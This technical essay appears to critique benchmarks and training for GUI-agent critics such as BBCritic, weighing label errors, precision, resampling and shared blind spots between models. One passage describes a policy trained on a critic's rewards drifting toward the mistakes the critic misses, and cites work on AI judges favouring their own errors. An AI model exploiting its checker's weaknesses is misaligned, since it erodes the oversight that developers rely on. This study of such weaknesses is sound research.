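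More data of the same kind would not solve this. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained image classifiers on data in which half of the labels had been made wrong at random. Accuracy on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell from 62.3% to 50.8%. Accuracy on the full set of 1,000 classes did not fall, though the noisy training also used more computation. An error that repeats in the same situation, like the one with the Back icon, would not average out as random errors can.

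The random-flip experiment therefore shows that BBCritic tolerates random labeling errors, but not that it tolerates the errors its harvesting rule could introduce by labeling valid actions as negatives. A closer test would use steps with several known valid actions, such as those in MobiBench, and label a growing share of the valid alternatives as negatives during training.

### What the rollouts add

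BBCritic trains for one epoch on the parser's negatives, then for two epochs on rollout actions mixed with some of the parser's negatives. Sun and colleagues tested the 3B version with each stage removed in turn. The critic chose among eight actions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B at each step of AndroidControl-High, where agents get only the overall goal.

| Training | Steps matching the recording | Score margin |
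|---|---|---|
| No critic | 57.9% | – |
| Parser stage only | 61.3% | 0.72 |
| Rollout stage only | 64.3% | 0.53 |
| Both stages | 66.5% | 0.99 |

Removing the rollout stage lowers the score by 5.2 points, and removing the parser stage lowers it by 2.2. However, the critic without the rollout stage is also trained for one pass instead of three, so some of the larger drop may come from the shorter training.

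The comparison of rollouts with the parser's highest-scoring negatives addresses this problem. Both critics started from the same parser-trained version and then trained on 16 hard negatives per AndroidControl step.

| Source of hard negatives | Reference action ranked first | Optimal above suboptimal | Suboptimal above distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser, highest-scoring | 60.5% | 79.3% | 47.5% |
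| Rollouts | 66.2% | 79.6% | 51.2% |

The 5.7-point gain in the first column is the best evidence that rollouts make useful training data. The 3.7-point gain in the last column could be noise.

The critic trained on the parser's highest-scoring negatives did no better than the one without a second stage of training, which got 61.3% of steps right after training on both data sets. One possible reason is that the parser's list lacked new mistakes. Another is that its highest-scoring elements included many valid actions, just as the top-ranked passages in *RocketQA* included many correct ones.

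What BBCritic-3B learned from rollouts carries over to a policy that didn't produce them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B both produced the rollouts and proposed the candidates in this test, so the rollouts could also have helped by training the critic on that same model's mistakes. But the critic helped UI-TARS-1.5-7B even more, raising its score from 56.6% to 69.2%.

*When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) found that adding negative passages written by a language model often made retrievers worse, partly because the retrievers learned to recognise where a passage came from. BBCritic could have learned a similar shortcut, but this would not explain its gains, because the same policy produced all eight candidates in the test.

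The labels are more reliable when the task is only to locate a named element, since a click is correct only if it lands inside the element's box. *Measure Twice, Click Once* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that untrained models could reject random points on a screenshot but struggled with points proposed by a model. The researchers trained one model both to propose points and to rank them, so the wrong points became harder to reject as the proposals improved. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test with high-resolution screens, rose from 50.1% to 58.7%. Because the proposals also improved, this result does not show how much of the gain came from the critic.

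### A jump that may compare two metrics

Sun and colleagues also report that rollouts raised "NDCG@all" on BBBench from 69.8 to 80.5, a far larger improvement than the pairwise results suggest. The higher score is close to the 80.56 that BBCritic-3B gets for NDCG over the full list in their main results. But in their experiment on the amount of training data, BBCritic-3B gets an "NDCG@all" of only 70.5 when trained on all the AndroidControl data, which is almost exactly its NDCG over the first eight ranks in the main results, 70.48.

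The most likely explanation is that the experiment on data amounts reports NDCG@8 under the wrong name. If the 69.8 is also an NDCG@8, the reported jump compares two different metrics, and the real improvement could be less than a point. The 69.8 could instead be a full-list score, since a critic can do well on neighbouring levels and still rank distractors above optimal actions. Recomputing one number would show which explanation is right. Until then, the 10.7-point jump should not count as evidence for rollouts.

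### Choosing among eight recorded-step candidates

Both sizes of BBCritic improve action choice in every offline test on recorded tasks. The table gives the share of steps at which the chosen action matches the recording.

| Policy | Test | No critic | BBCritic-3B | BBCritic-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AndroidControl, goal only | 57.9% | 66.5% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AndroidControl, with step instructions | 81.2% | 86.9% | 87.4% |
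| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GUI Odyssey | 47.2% | 62.3% | 62.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | AndroidControl, goal only | 56.6% | 69.2% | 70.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | AndroidControl, with step instructions | 69.2% | 81.4% | 81.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GUI Odyssey | 50.5% | 64.5% | 66.4% |

In the first row, a perfect critic would reach only 76.6%, because the reference action is missing from the candidates at the other steps. BBCritic-7B achieves about half of the possible gain, (67.7 − 57.9)/(76.6 − 57.9) = 52%. An agent might get some of that gain without a critic by taking the action that appears most often among the eight candidates, but the comparison does not include this option.

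GAIA's gains were usually smaller than BBCritic's. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 3.2 points on AndroidControl when given only the goal. But the two teams started from different baselines, 60.6% for Wang and colleagues and 57.9% for Sun and colleagues. GAIA's policies also sampled only from the most likely continuations, which probably gave the critic fewer distinct actions to choose from. For UI-TARS-1.5 on the same test, Sun and colleagues report a gain of 7.4 points with GAIA, while Wang and colleagues report 9.8. On GUI Odyssey, GAIA improved that policy by 17.3 points, more than BBCritic did.

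### Live tasks

On AndroidWorld, where the agent has to complete the whole task, the gains are smaller:

| Critic for Qwen2.5-VL | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 25.5% |
| GAIA, ranking the candidates | 26.8% |
| GAIA, accepting or rejecting | 27.2% |
| GUI-Critic-R1, accepting or rejecting | 29.4% |
| BBCritic-3B | 29.8% |
| BBCritic-7B | 30.2% |

AndroidWorld has 116 tasks, as Qian notes, so BBCritic-7B leads GUI-Critic-R1 by about one task. That lead does not support the claim that ranking critics work better than binary ones. BBCritic-7B leads GAIA by three or four tasks, which is also too few to establish whether the claim is true.

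Even the improvement over having no critic, a net gain of five or six tasks, is uncertain, because a critic normally causes some failures as well as preventing some. If BBCritic gained ten tasks and lost five, a critic with no real effect would produce an imbalance at least that large about 30% of the time. Repeated runs would reduce this uncertainty, but Sun and colleagues do not report how many runs they did. The policy is also weak by current standards. Qian describes Minitap, a multi-agent system that completes all of AndroidWorld's tasks.

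### Better choices without a better middle

BBCritic-3B and BBCritic-7B clearly choose better actions offline, yet on BBBench they are close to chance at ranking suboptimal actions above distractors. These results are consistent because the offline tests don't score that distinction. If the recorded action is Buy Now and the policy proposes only Add to Cart and the cart icon, the step counts as wrong whichever one the critic picks. If Buy Now is among the candidates, the step counts as correct as long as the critic ranks it first, however it orders the other two.

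The training has the same limitation, since it rewards the critic for ranking the recorded action first and labels every other action as wrong. BBCritic's offline gains are evidence that it learned to identify the recorded action, which is usually a good one, but not that it can tell which of the other actions would help.

Much of the improvement may come from matching instructions to screen elements. On ScreenSpot V2, where the agent only has to find the element an instruction describes, BBCritic-7B raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 66.8% to 81.0%. BBCritic-7B had trained only on phone tasks, while the test also includes websites and desktop programs. On Mind2Web, which uses steps from longer web tasks, the gain was 4.4 points, or 7.3 when the critic's training included web data.

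The finer distinction should matter more in live use, where a slow but valid action can still lead to success. But by a rough calculation, the live gain is much smaller. If a task took eight independent steps, raising its success rate from 25.5% to 30.2% would require a relative increase of only about 2% in each step's chance of success. On AndroidControl, BBCritic-7B raised the share of matching steps by 17% in relative terms.

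Three things could each explain part of this difference: BBCritic's poor ranking of mid-quality actions, the agent's ability to recover from mistakes, and offline gains that came from learning the demonstrators' habits. To separate these explanations, researchers could check how often the critic picks a valid candidate at steps where none of the eight is optimal but at least one is valid.

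## What failing or passing the test shows about robustness

An evaluator is robust if it keeps telling right actions from wrong ones when the policy, the app or the task changes. Sun and colleagues conclude that critics trained on correct/incorrect labels fall short of this and are "brittle when facing ambiguous candidates in real-world rollouts". Getting from a low score on harvested errors to a conclusion like that takes five premises:

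1. The actions that the test counts as wrong really are wrong.
2. They are plausible because of what they mean.
3. The evaluator fails on them because it takes being related to the task for making progress, not because it misreads the screen or lacks the history.
4. They resemble the wrong actions that the evaluator will meet in use.
5. An evaluator that fails on them will also fail in use.

Not every conclusion needs all five. A developer deciding whether a critic should supervise a particular agent can ignore why the critic makes mistakes, as long as the test resembles actual use and predicts live failures. But anyone who concludes that the critic doesn't understand the task has to rule out other causes of its mistakes, such as a misread icon.

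### Are the items wrong?

Peng and colleagues' audit found 30 valid actions among 100 supposedly wrong ones in WebArbiter's training data. A good critic accepts such actions, and a test with those labels would count each acceptance as an error. Let *m* be the share of supposedly wrong actions that are valid, *t* the rate at which the critic accepts valid actions, and *f* its true false acceptance rate. The test then measures

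(1 − *m*)*f* + *mt*.

Suppose the measured rate is 40% and *t* is 90%. If 30% of the items are mislabelled, the true rate is (0.40 − 0.27)/0.70, or 19%, so bad labels could account for about half of the apparent weakness. If 12% are mislabelled, the true rate is 33%. These estimates favour the critic because they assume it accepts an unusual detour as readily as the obvious route.

The objection is strong against raw harvests but much weaker against BBBench, where three people labelled every candidate and a replay settled disagreements. But Phang and colleagues found that hard items also tend to be the ones people disagree about, so a critic's errors on BBBench may cluster on the benchmark's least certain labels. Sun and colleagues could check this without new annotation by scoring critics separately on the unanimous and disputed candidates. If critics ranked suboptimal actions well above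 distractors among the unanimous candidates, the near-chance results would be due mostly to the labels.

### Are they plausible?

Some harvested errors are taps that miss the intended button. A critic that accepts one has probably misjudged where the tap lands rather than what the task requires.

Implausible items make a pass weaker evidence of robustness, because an action such as tapping blank space is easy to reject. They don't excuse a failure, because a critic that accepts actions no sensible person would try is less reliable than the test was meant to show.

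Researchers could test whether the meaning of wrong actions drives a critic's errors by showing people each page as it was before the action and asking whether someone who understood the task might reasonably try that action. If the critic accepts wrong actions more often when people rate them as more reasonable, meaning probably drives its errors. A flat rate would suggest another cause, such as the format of the action. The ratings would also let researchers compare two tests whose wrong actions came from different policies.

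### Relatedness or missing information

The cart icon on the sweater page is a distractor only if the sweater is not in the cart yet. If the agent added the sweater one step earlier, tapping the icon is a sensible next step, and the page may look almost the same. A critic that doesn't see the history can't distinguish the two situations, and BBCritic may not see it. For such a critic, giving the icon a middling score would be a reasonable response to missing information, not a sign that it confuses related actions with ones that make progress.

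It is also hard to rule out that the critic misread the screen. A circle around the tap shows the critic where it would land, but not what an unlabelled icon does.

Some evidence suggests that evaluators confuse relatedness with progress. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined the mistakes strong models made when checking agents' finished work against lists of requirements. In one common type of mistake, the model took partial evidence as proof that the agent had met the whole requirement, which is similar to treating a visit to the cart as a purchase. In the other common type, the model added conditions that the requirement did not contain, so a general tendency to accept anything relevant cannot explain all the errors.

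In *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, untrained evaluators did considerably better when given predicted outcomes, which suggests that they fail to foresee what an action does. This may be the same fault as judging actions by relatedness, since an evaluator that cannot predict the effect of a tap has little else to go on.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the evaluator one more piece of information at a time about a distractor that it had accepted:

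| Added information | Likely reason for the mistake if the evaluator now rejects the action |
|---|---|
| The name and function of the element under the tap | It misread the screen |
| The full history | It did not know what the agent had already done |
| The screen that follows the tap | It failed to foresee the effect |

If the critic still approves the tap after seeing an empty cart, relatedness is the best remaining explanation. A second version would keep the page and the action fixed and change only whether the history includes adding the sweater to the cart. A critic that tracks progress should score the tap on the icon much higher when the history includes that step, while one that relies on relatedness would give it about the same score either way.

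If the critic failed because the history was missing, it would still be unreliable when used without that history. But the fix would be to supply the history rather than to train the critic on more semantic hard negatives.

### How much an accepted action is worth

Whether the items resemble the errors in use matters because a critic's value depends on its false acceptance rate for the policy it supervises. Let *p* be the share of the policy's proposals that are right. With *t* and *f* as before, a share *pt* of all proposals is right and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* is wrong and accepted. The precision is therefore

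*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Qwen2.5-VL-7B matches the recorded action at 58% of AndroidControl steps when it gets only the overall goal, so 0.58 is a reasonable value for *p*. With *t* = 0.9, the results are:

| Wrong proposals accepted (*f*) | Accepted actions that are right |
|---|---|
| 5% | 96% |
| 20% | 86% |
| 40% | 76% |
| 90% | 58% |

In the last row, the critic accepts right and wrong actions equally often and adds nothing.

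The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted action is right are *p*/(1 − *p*) multiplied by *t*/*f*, so the critic affects them only through the ratio *t*/*f*. With the acceptance rates estimated from OS-Critic Bench and *p* = 0.58, the actions accepted by GPT-5, the stricter critic, would be right 74% to 80% of the time, compared with about 71% for OS-Oracle-7B. However, an agent would need fewer attempts to get an action approved by OS-Oracle-7B.

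Differences in precision compound over a task. If a task takes eight independent steps and any wrong action makes it fail, an agent succeeds 73% of the time with the critic that accepts 5% of wrong proposals and 11% of the time with the critic that accepts 40%.

Easy negatives make a critic look more useful than it is. Suppose a critic accepts 40% of the plausible wrong actions and 1% of the unrelated ones. In BBBench's mix, where 82% of the actions that make no progress are unrelated errors, its false acceptance rate is 8%, and the formula gives a precision of 94%. If the policy rarely proposes unrelated actions, so that nearly all of its own mistakes are plausible, the same critic's precision in use is about 76%.

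### Why sampling again does not help

A developer might hope to compensate for a weak critic by sampling until it accepts something. With fixed values of *p*, *t* and *f*, this changes how often the agent gets an approved action, but not how often the approved action is right. Let *R* be the probability that the critic rejects a proposal. The probability that the first *k* − 1 proposals fail and the *k*th is right and accepted is *R*^(*k*−1)*pt*. Adding this up over all *k* gives

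*pt* / (1 − *R*) = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

which is the precision for a single attempt. An action accepted on the fiftieth attempt is no more likely to be right than one accepted on the first.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that the real situation is worse because tasks differ in difficulty. The paper studies programs that were written by language models and accepted or rejected by a small set of unit tests. In its model of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of the tasks are easy (this figure is unrelated to *p* above). Llama solves the easy tasks 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time. The unit tests accept every correct program and 25% of the incorrect ones.

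With these values, a program accepted on the first attempt is right 84% of the time, compared with 58% for one accepted on the second and 38% for one accepted on the fourth. Easy tasks mostly succeed on the first attempt, so a task that needs a fourth is almost certainly hard. Even with unlimited attempts, the system gets a right program for 72% of the tasks.

Stroebl and colleagues also worked out how many attempts are worthwhile when accepting a wrong program does harm. When that harm was four times the benefit of accepting a right program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined this way. This probably applies to agents too, since some pages are much more confusing than others. If a critic has rejected several proposals for the same step, the next one it accepts deserves more suspicion.

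The critic's other mistake, rejecting right actions, does less harm here because the agent can usually get another right proposal by drawing more samples. A developer who can draw those extra samples should therefore prefer a stricter cut-off if it improves *t*/*f*.

In best-of-*N* selection, by contrast, more candidates make it more likely that a right action is available, but also that the policy produces the one wrong action that the critic scores above the right one. If the policy proposes that wrong action 5% of the time and samples are independent, raising *N* from eight to 64 increases the chance that it is among the candidates from about 34% to about 96%.

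### Do agents make these errors in use?

*f* is an average over many wrong actions, so it depends on how those actions were produced. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), each wrong output has its own probability of getting past the checker. The outputs that matter most are those the generator tends to produce and the checker nearly always accepts. The paper concludes that any measurement has to use the generator's own errors, because a checker may do very well on artificial errors but badly on the generator's. By this standard, harvested rollouts are a better source of wrong actions than random buttons or rule-made errors, provided that they come from the policy the critic will supervise.

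Even the right policy may make different errors in use than in the test, because in use it doesn't always start from the screens of a successful demonstration. In MobiBench, the source of BBBench's screens, Im and colleagues rewrite an agent's history as though it had taken the recorded action. This makes the test reproducible, but it also means that critics never have to judge an agent that has been lost for several steps.

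In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,500 runs by 12 agents on OSWorld and had human experts locate the action that caused each failure. Annotators also marked the first step at which the error became recognisable in 300 failed runs. Compared with the errors in three existing training sets, the agents' real errors involved planning and misjudged progress more often, and simple slips less often. More of them also became recognisable only after several steps.

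A critic that sees only the present screen has little chance of catching a mistake that nobody could recognise until three screens later. A test built from single actions will tend to omit such mistakes or label them as progress, because nothing looks wrong yet when one action is replayed. However, Bu and colleagues compared the agents' errors with training data from human demonstrations and artificial reflection, not with harvested rollouts, which may be closer to real errors.

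Their benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, would allow a direct test. It has 1,216 cases covering 11 types of error, and each case can restore the computer to the moment of the mistake. The benchmark measures whether agents recover, but researchers could instead show a critic the action that caused each failure and measure its false acceptance rate by error type. They could then collect wrong actions from the same agents at recorded screens and measure the critic's false acceptance rate on those. If the rates were close, the collected actions would be a good substitute for live errors, and they are easier to collect.

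### Does failing the test predict failing the task?

An accepted mistake need not ruin the task, because the agent may notice and recover. In GUI-RobustEval, Qwen3-VL-Plus still completed 55.1% of the tasks when it took over immediately after a serious error, and 33.5% when it took over five steps later. GPT-5.1 completed 23.4% and 11.2%, respectively. Bu and colleagues chose errors that had caused real runs to fail, so agents probably recover more often from an ordinary wrong tap.

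When an agent can recover from mistakes, the difference in success rate between a good critic and a bad one shrinks but does not disappear. If the agent in the eight-step example recovers from 55% of accepted mistakes, its success rate rises from 73% to 87% with the critic that accepts 5% of wrong actions, and from 11% to 40% with the critic that accepts 40% of them.

He and colleagues raise a more serious objection for critics used in training. Their lenient critic trained a policy about as well as their stricter one. There is a theoretical reason to expect this. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) summarises earlier work on GRPO, the training method that He and colleagues use. In one model it describes, training moves in the right direction whenever *t* − *f* is positive, meaning that the critic accepts a larger share of right actions than of wrong ones. A critic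 that accepts 90% of right actions and 70% of wrong ones meets this condition, even though as a veto it would block only 30% of wrong actions.

The same summary notes that this model treats the critic's errors as independent, which they probably aren't with semantic distractors. A critic might have *t* − *f* well above zero over all pages but below zero on shopping pages, where it scores the cart icon above Add to Cart. Training would then improve the policy in most apps while teaching it to open the cart without adding the item. An average success rate could easily hide this, so failures on harvested errors may still be harmful in training. The objection shows only that the overall false acceptance rate is a poor predictor of the result.

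There is little evidence from live tasks about critics that select or veto actions. Critics tested on AndroidWorld differ by only a few tasks, which is too few to establish whether BBBench scores predict the differences. A better study would measure the false acceptance rates of ten or more critics on errors harvested from one policy, then have each critic supervise that policy on several hundred live tasks. Even if critics with lower false acceptance rates led to more successes, other differences between the critics could explain the correlation. Researchers could settle this by replacing a critic's verdict with a human's only when the candidates include a semantic distractor, since any gain in success would come from those decisions.

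### Shared blind spots

A policy and a critic from the same model family may make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models judge the answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. They also measured how similar each pair of models was.

Plain agreement is a bad measure of similarity, because two accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. The standard correction is

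(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of yes/no questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Goel and colleagues extended this measure to account for which wrong answer each model favours and how strongly.

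All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B to be correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Similarity and marks were still correlated after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, with coefficients from 0.35 to 0.65. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation. It is also impossible to tell from an overall mark whether a judge accepted more wrong answers from similar models or rejected fewer right ones.

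*Verification Mirage* (2026) studied only wrong answers. Six models answered questions about medical images, and every model then judged the same set of wrong answers without knowing where they came from. Even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was in general and how hard each model's errors were to catch, models were more likely to accept wrong answers they had produced themselves. The task involves images, so it is somewhat closer to screenshots than exam questions are, but I would not expect the effect to be the same size for taps on a phone.

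A second critic helps less if it tends to make the same errors as the first. Suppose 58% of proposed actions are right, two critics each accept 90% of right actions and 40% of wrong ones, and the agent acts only if both approve. If their errors are independent, they both accept 16% of wrong actions, and precision, the share of approved actions that are right, rises from 76% to 87%. If they accept exactly the same actions, the second critic changes nothing. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of open-weight models that judged the same claims. With that correlation, the two critics would both accept about 22% of wrong actions, and precision would be 84%. Combining models from different families lowered the correlation in that study but did not eliminate the shared errors.

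Asking one critic several times can help even less. If the critic independently has a 40% chance of accepting any wrong action each time, requiring three approvals lets through 6.4% of them (0.4³). If it instead always accepts the same 40% of wrong actions and always rejects the rest, requiring three approvals still lets through 40%. A single round of testing gives the same false acceptance rate in both cases, so a developer has to repeat the judgements on each item to tell them apart.

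Some evidence, however, suggests that different models make different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* reports that the error sets of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The paper takes this as a sign that each model has its own weaknesses. But models with a low overlap can still share more errors than chance predicts. If overlap means shared errors as a proportion of all the errors that either of two models makes, two models that are each wrong 20% of the time, independently of each other, would overlap by only 0.04/0.36, or 11%. Chance would produce an overlap of 16.1% if each model were wrong about 28% of the time. At lower error rates, a 16.1% overlap would be more than chance predicts, so whether these results contradict Goel and colleagues depends on how often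 the models were wrong.

### Is a test built from one model's mistakes fair?

If models tend to accept their own errors, a benchmark of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mistakes will be harder for Qwen models than for equally good judges from another family. The filtered tests of Phang and colleagues had a similar bias. A model typically ranked several places lower when the filtering model shared its pretrained base. They also found signs of this bias in tests that people wrote to defeat a particular model. RoBERTa-large scored markedly below chance on the two rounds of questions written against it.

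The comparison is inexact because filtering is designed to keep the examples a model misjudges, whereas harvesting keeps the mistakes it makes as an agent. Harvesting should therefore put the model at less of a disadvantage, unless its mistakes in acting and judging have the same cause.

The disadvantage is unfair in a general ranking of evaluators. But for a developer who plans to have one Qwen model check another, the test should measure the extra difficulty, because a more balanced collection of errors would make the pair look safer than it is. Benchmarks could serve both purposes by collecting errors from several unrelated policies and reporting a separate score for each combination of policy and evaluator. The developer could then look up the relevant pair, and a ranking could average the scores for pairs in which the policy and evaluator are unrelated.

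### Passing and a newer policy

If a critic rejects 95% of the wrong actions in a carefully labelled set from one policy's rollouts, it can probably catch most of that policy's errors, but the result is weaker evidence that it will catch the errors of a different policy.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic and judge one another's solutions. When the solver was stronger, judges rejected a much smaller share of its wrong solutions but accepted only a slightly larger share of its right ones. Harder problems don't seem to explain this, because difficulty had no consistent effect on how often judges caught wrong solutions. The results suggest that stronger models make more convincing mistakes, and no available evidence from agents is as strong, although a written solution gives a model more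 room to be persuasive than a tap on a screen does.

For the strongest solvers, GPT-4o, the stronger judge, improved the results only slightly more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did.

Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs from weaker models were more often wrong. This finding and that of Zhou and colleagues can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Suppose a weak policy is right 30% of the time and the critic accepts 20% of its mistakes, while a strong policy is right 80% of the time and the critic accepts 40% of its mistakes. If the critic accepts 90% of correct actions (*t* = 0.9), the accepted actions are right 66% of the time for the weak policy and 90% for the strong one. The critic is twice as likely to accept a mistake from the strong policy, but that policy makes far fewer mistakes. Upgrading the policy can therefore make the agent more reliable while making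 the critic less reliable, and only a new harvest would reveal the change in the critic.

### Passing and a policy trained against the critic

A fixed test shows even less about robustness once the critic's verdicts are used as a training reward. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model trained on feedback from an imperfect checker may learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses instead of solving the task.

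A simple example shows how quickly this could happen without any deliberate deception. Suppose a policy is right 58% of the time. Of its mistakes, 90% are of kinds that the critic accepts 2% of the time, and 10% are of a kind that the critic accepts 90% of the time. The overall false acceptance rate is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 10.8%,

which would look respectable on a benchmark. Now the developer trains the policy to imitate exactly the actions that the critic accepted, with *t* = 0.9 as before.

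| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that are right | 58% | 92% |
| Mistakes of the kind the critic misses | 10% | 83% |
| False acceptance rate on the policy's current mistakes | 11% | 75% |
| Accepted actions that are right | 92% | 93% |

Training has made the policy much better, but the critic now has almost nothing left to contribute because it cannot detect most of the remaining mistakes. The critic's score on the original benchmark would still be the same.

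Results from He and colleagues are mildly reassuring. They trained a policy on a critic's rewards for ten rounds, and its success rate on WebVoyager rose from 27.5% to 42.4%. GPT-5 judged the finished runs, so the gain was not simply the policy getting better at earning the critic's rewards. However, GPT-5 may make some of the same mistakes as the critic, and overall success would also rise in the example above. Sun and colleagues leave the use of BBCritic as a training reward to future work. Anyone who tries it could collect new mistakes after each round, have people label a few hundred, and check whether the false acceptance rate rises.

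### Errors that never appeared

A harvest tests a critic only on errors that the policy made while researchers were sampling. If a critic rejects all of 350 wrong actions, its actual false acceptance rate on errors of that kind could still be about 0.9%, since a critic with that rate would get a perfect score roughly one time in twenty. The result sets no limit on the rate for other kinds of error.

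Rare errors matter if they have serious consequences. An action with a probability of 0.1% per step will usually be absent from 64 samples, but an agent that takes a million steps would propose it about a thousand times. Opening an empty cart does little harm, but if the action deletes a folder or pays the wrong person, the critic's response to it may matter more than the critic's score on everything else.

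Some errors come from the environment rather than the policy's habits. Bu and colleagues list separate benchmarks for disturbances in the environment, such as D-GARA, and for attackers who try to mislead the agent, such as RedTeamCUA. A policy sampled on ordinary pages will not produce the mistakes it would make when shown a fake payment button.

Rule-made errors are artificial, but they are useful here because a developer can test the critic without waiting for an agent to make them. The developer can list the irreversible actions in an app, pair each with a task for which it would be wrong, and check that the critic rejects every one.
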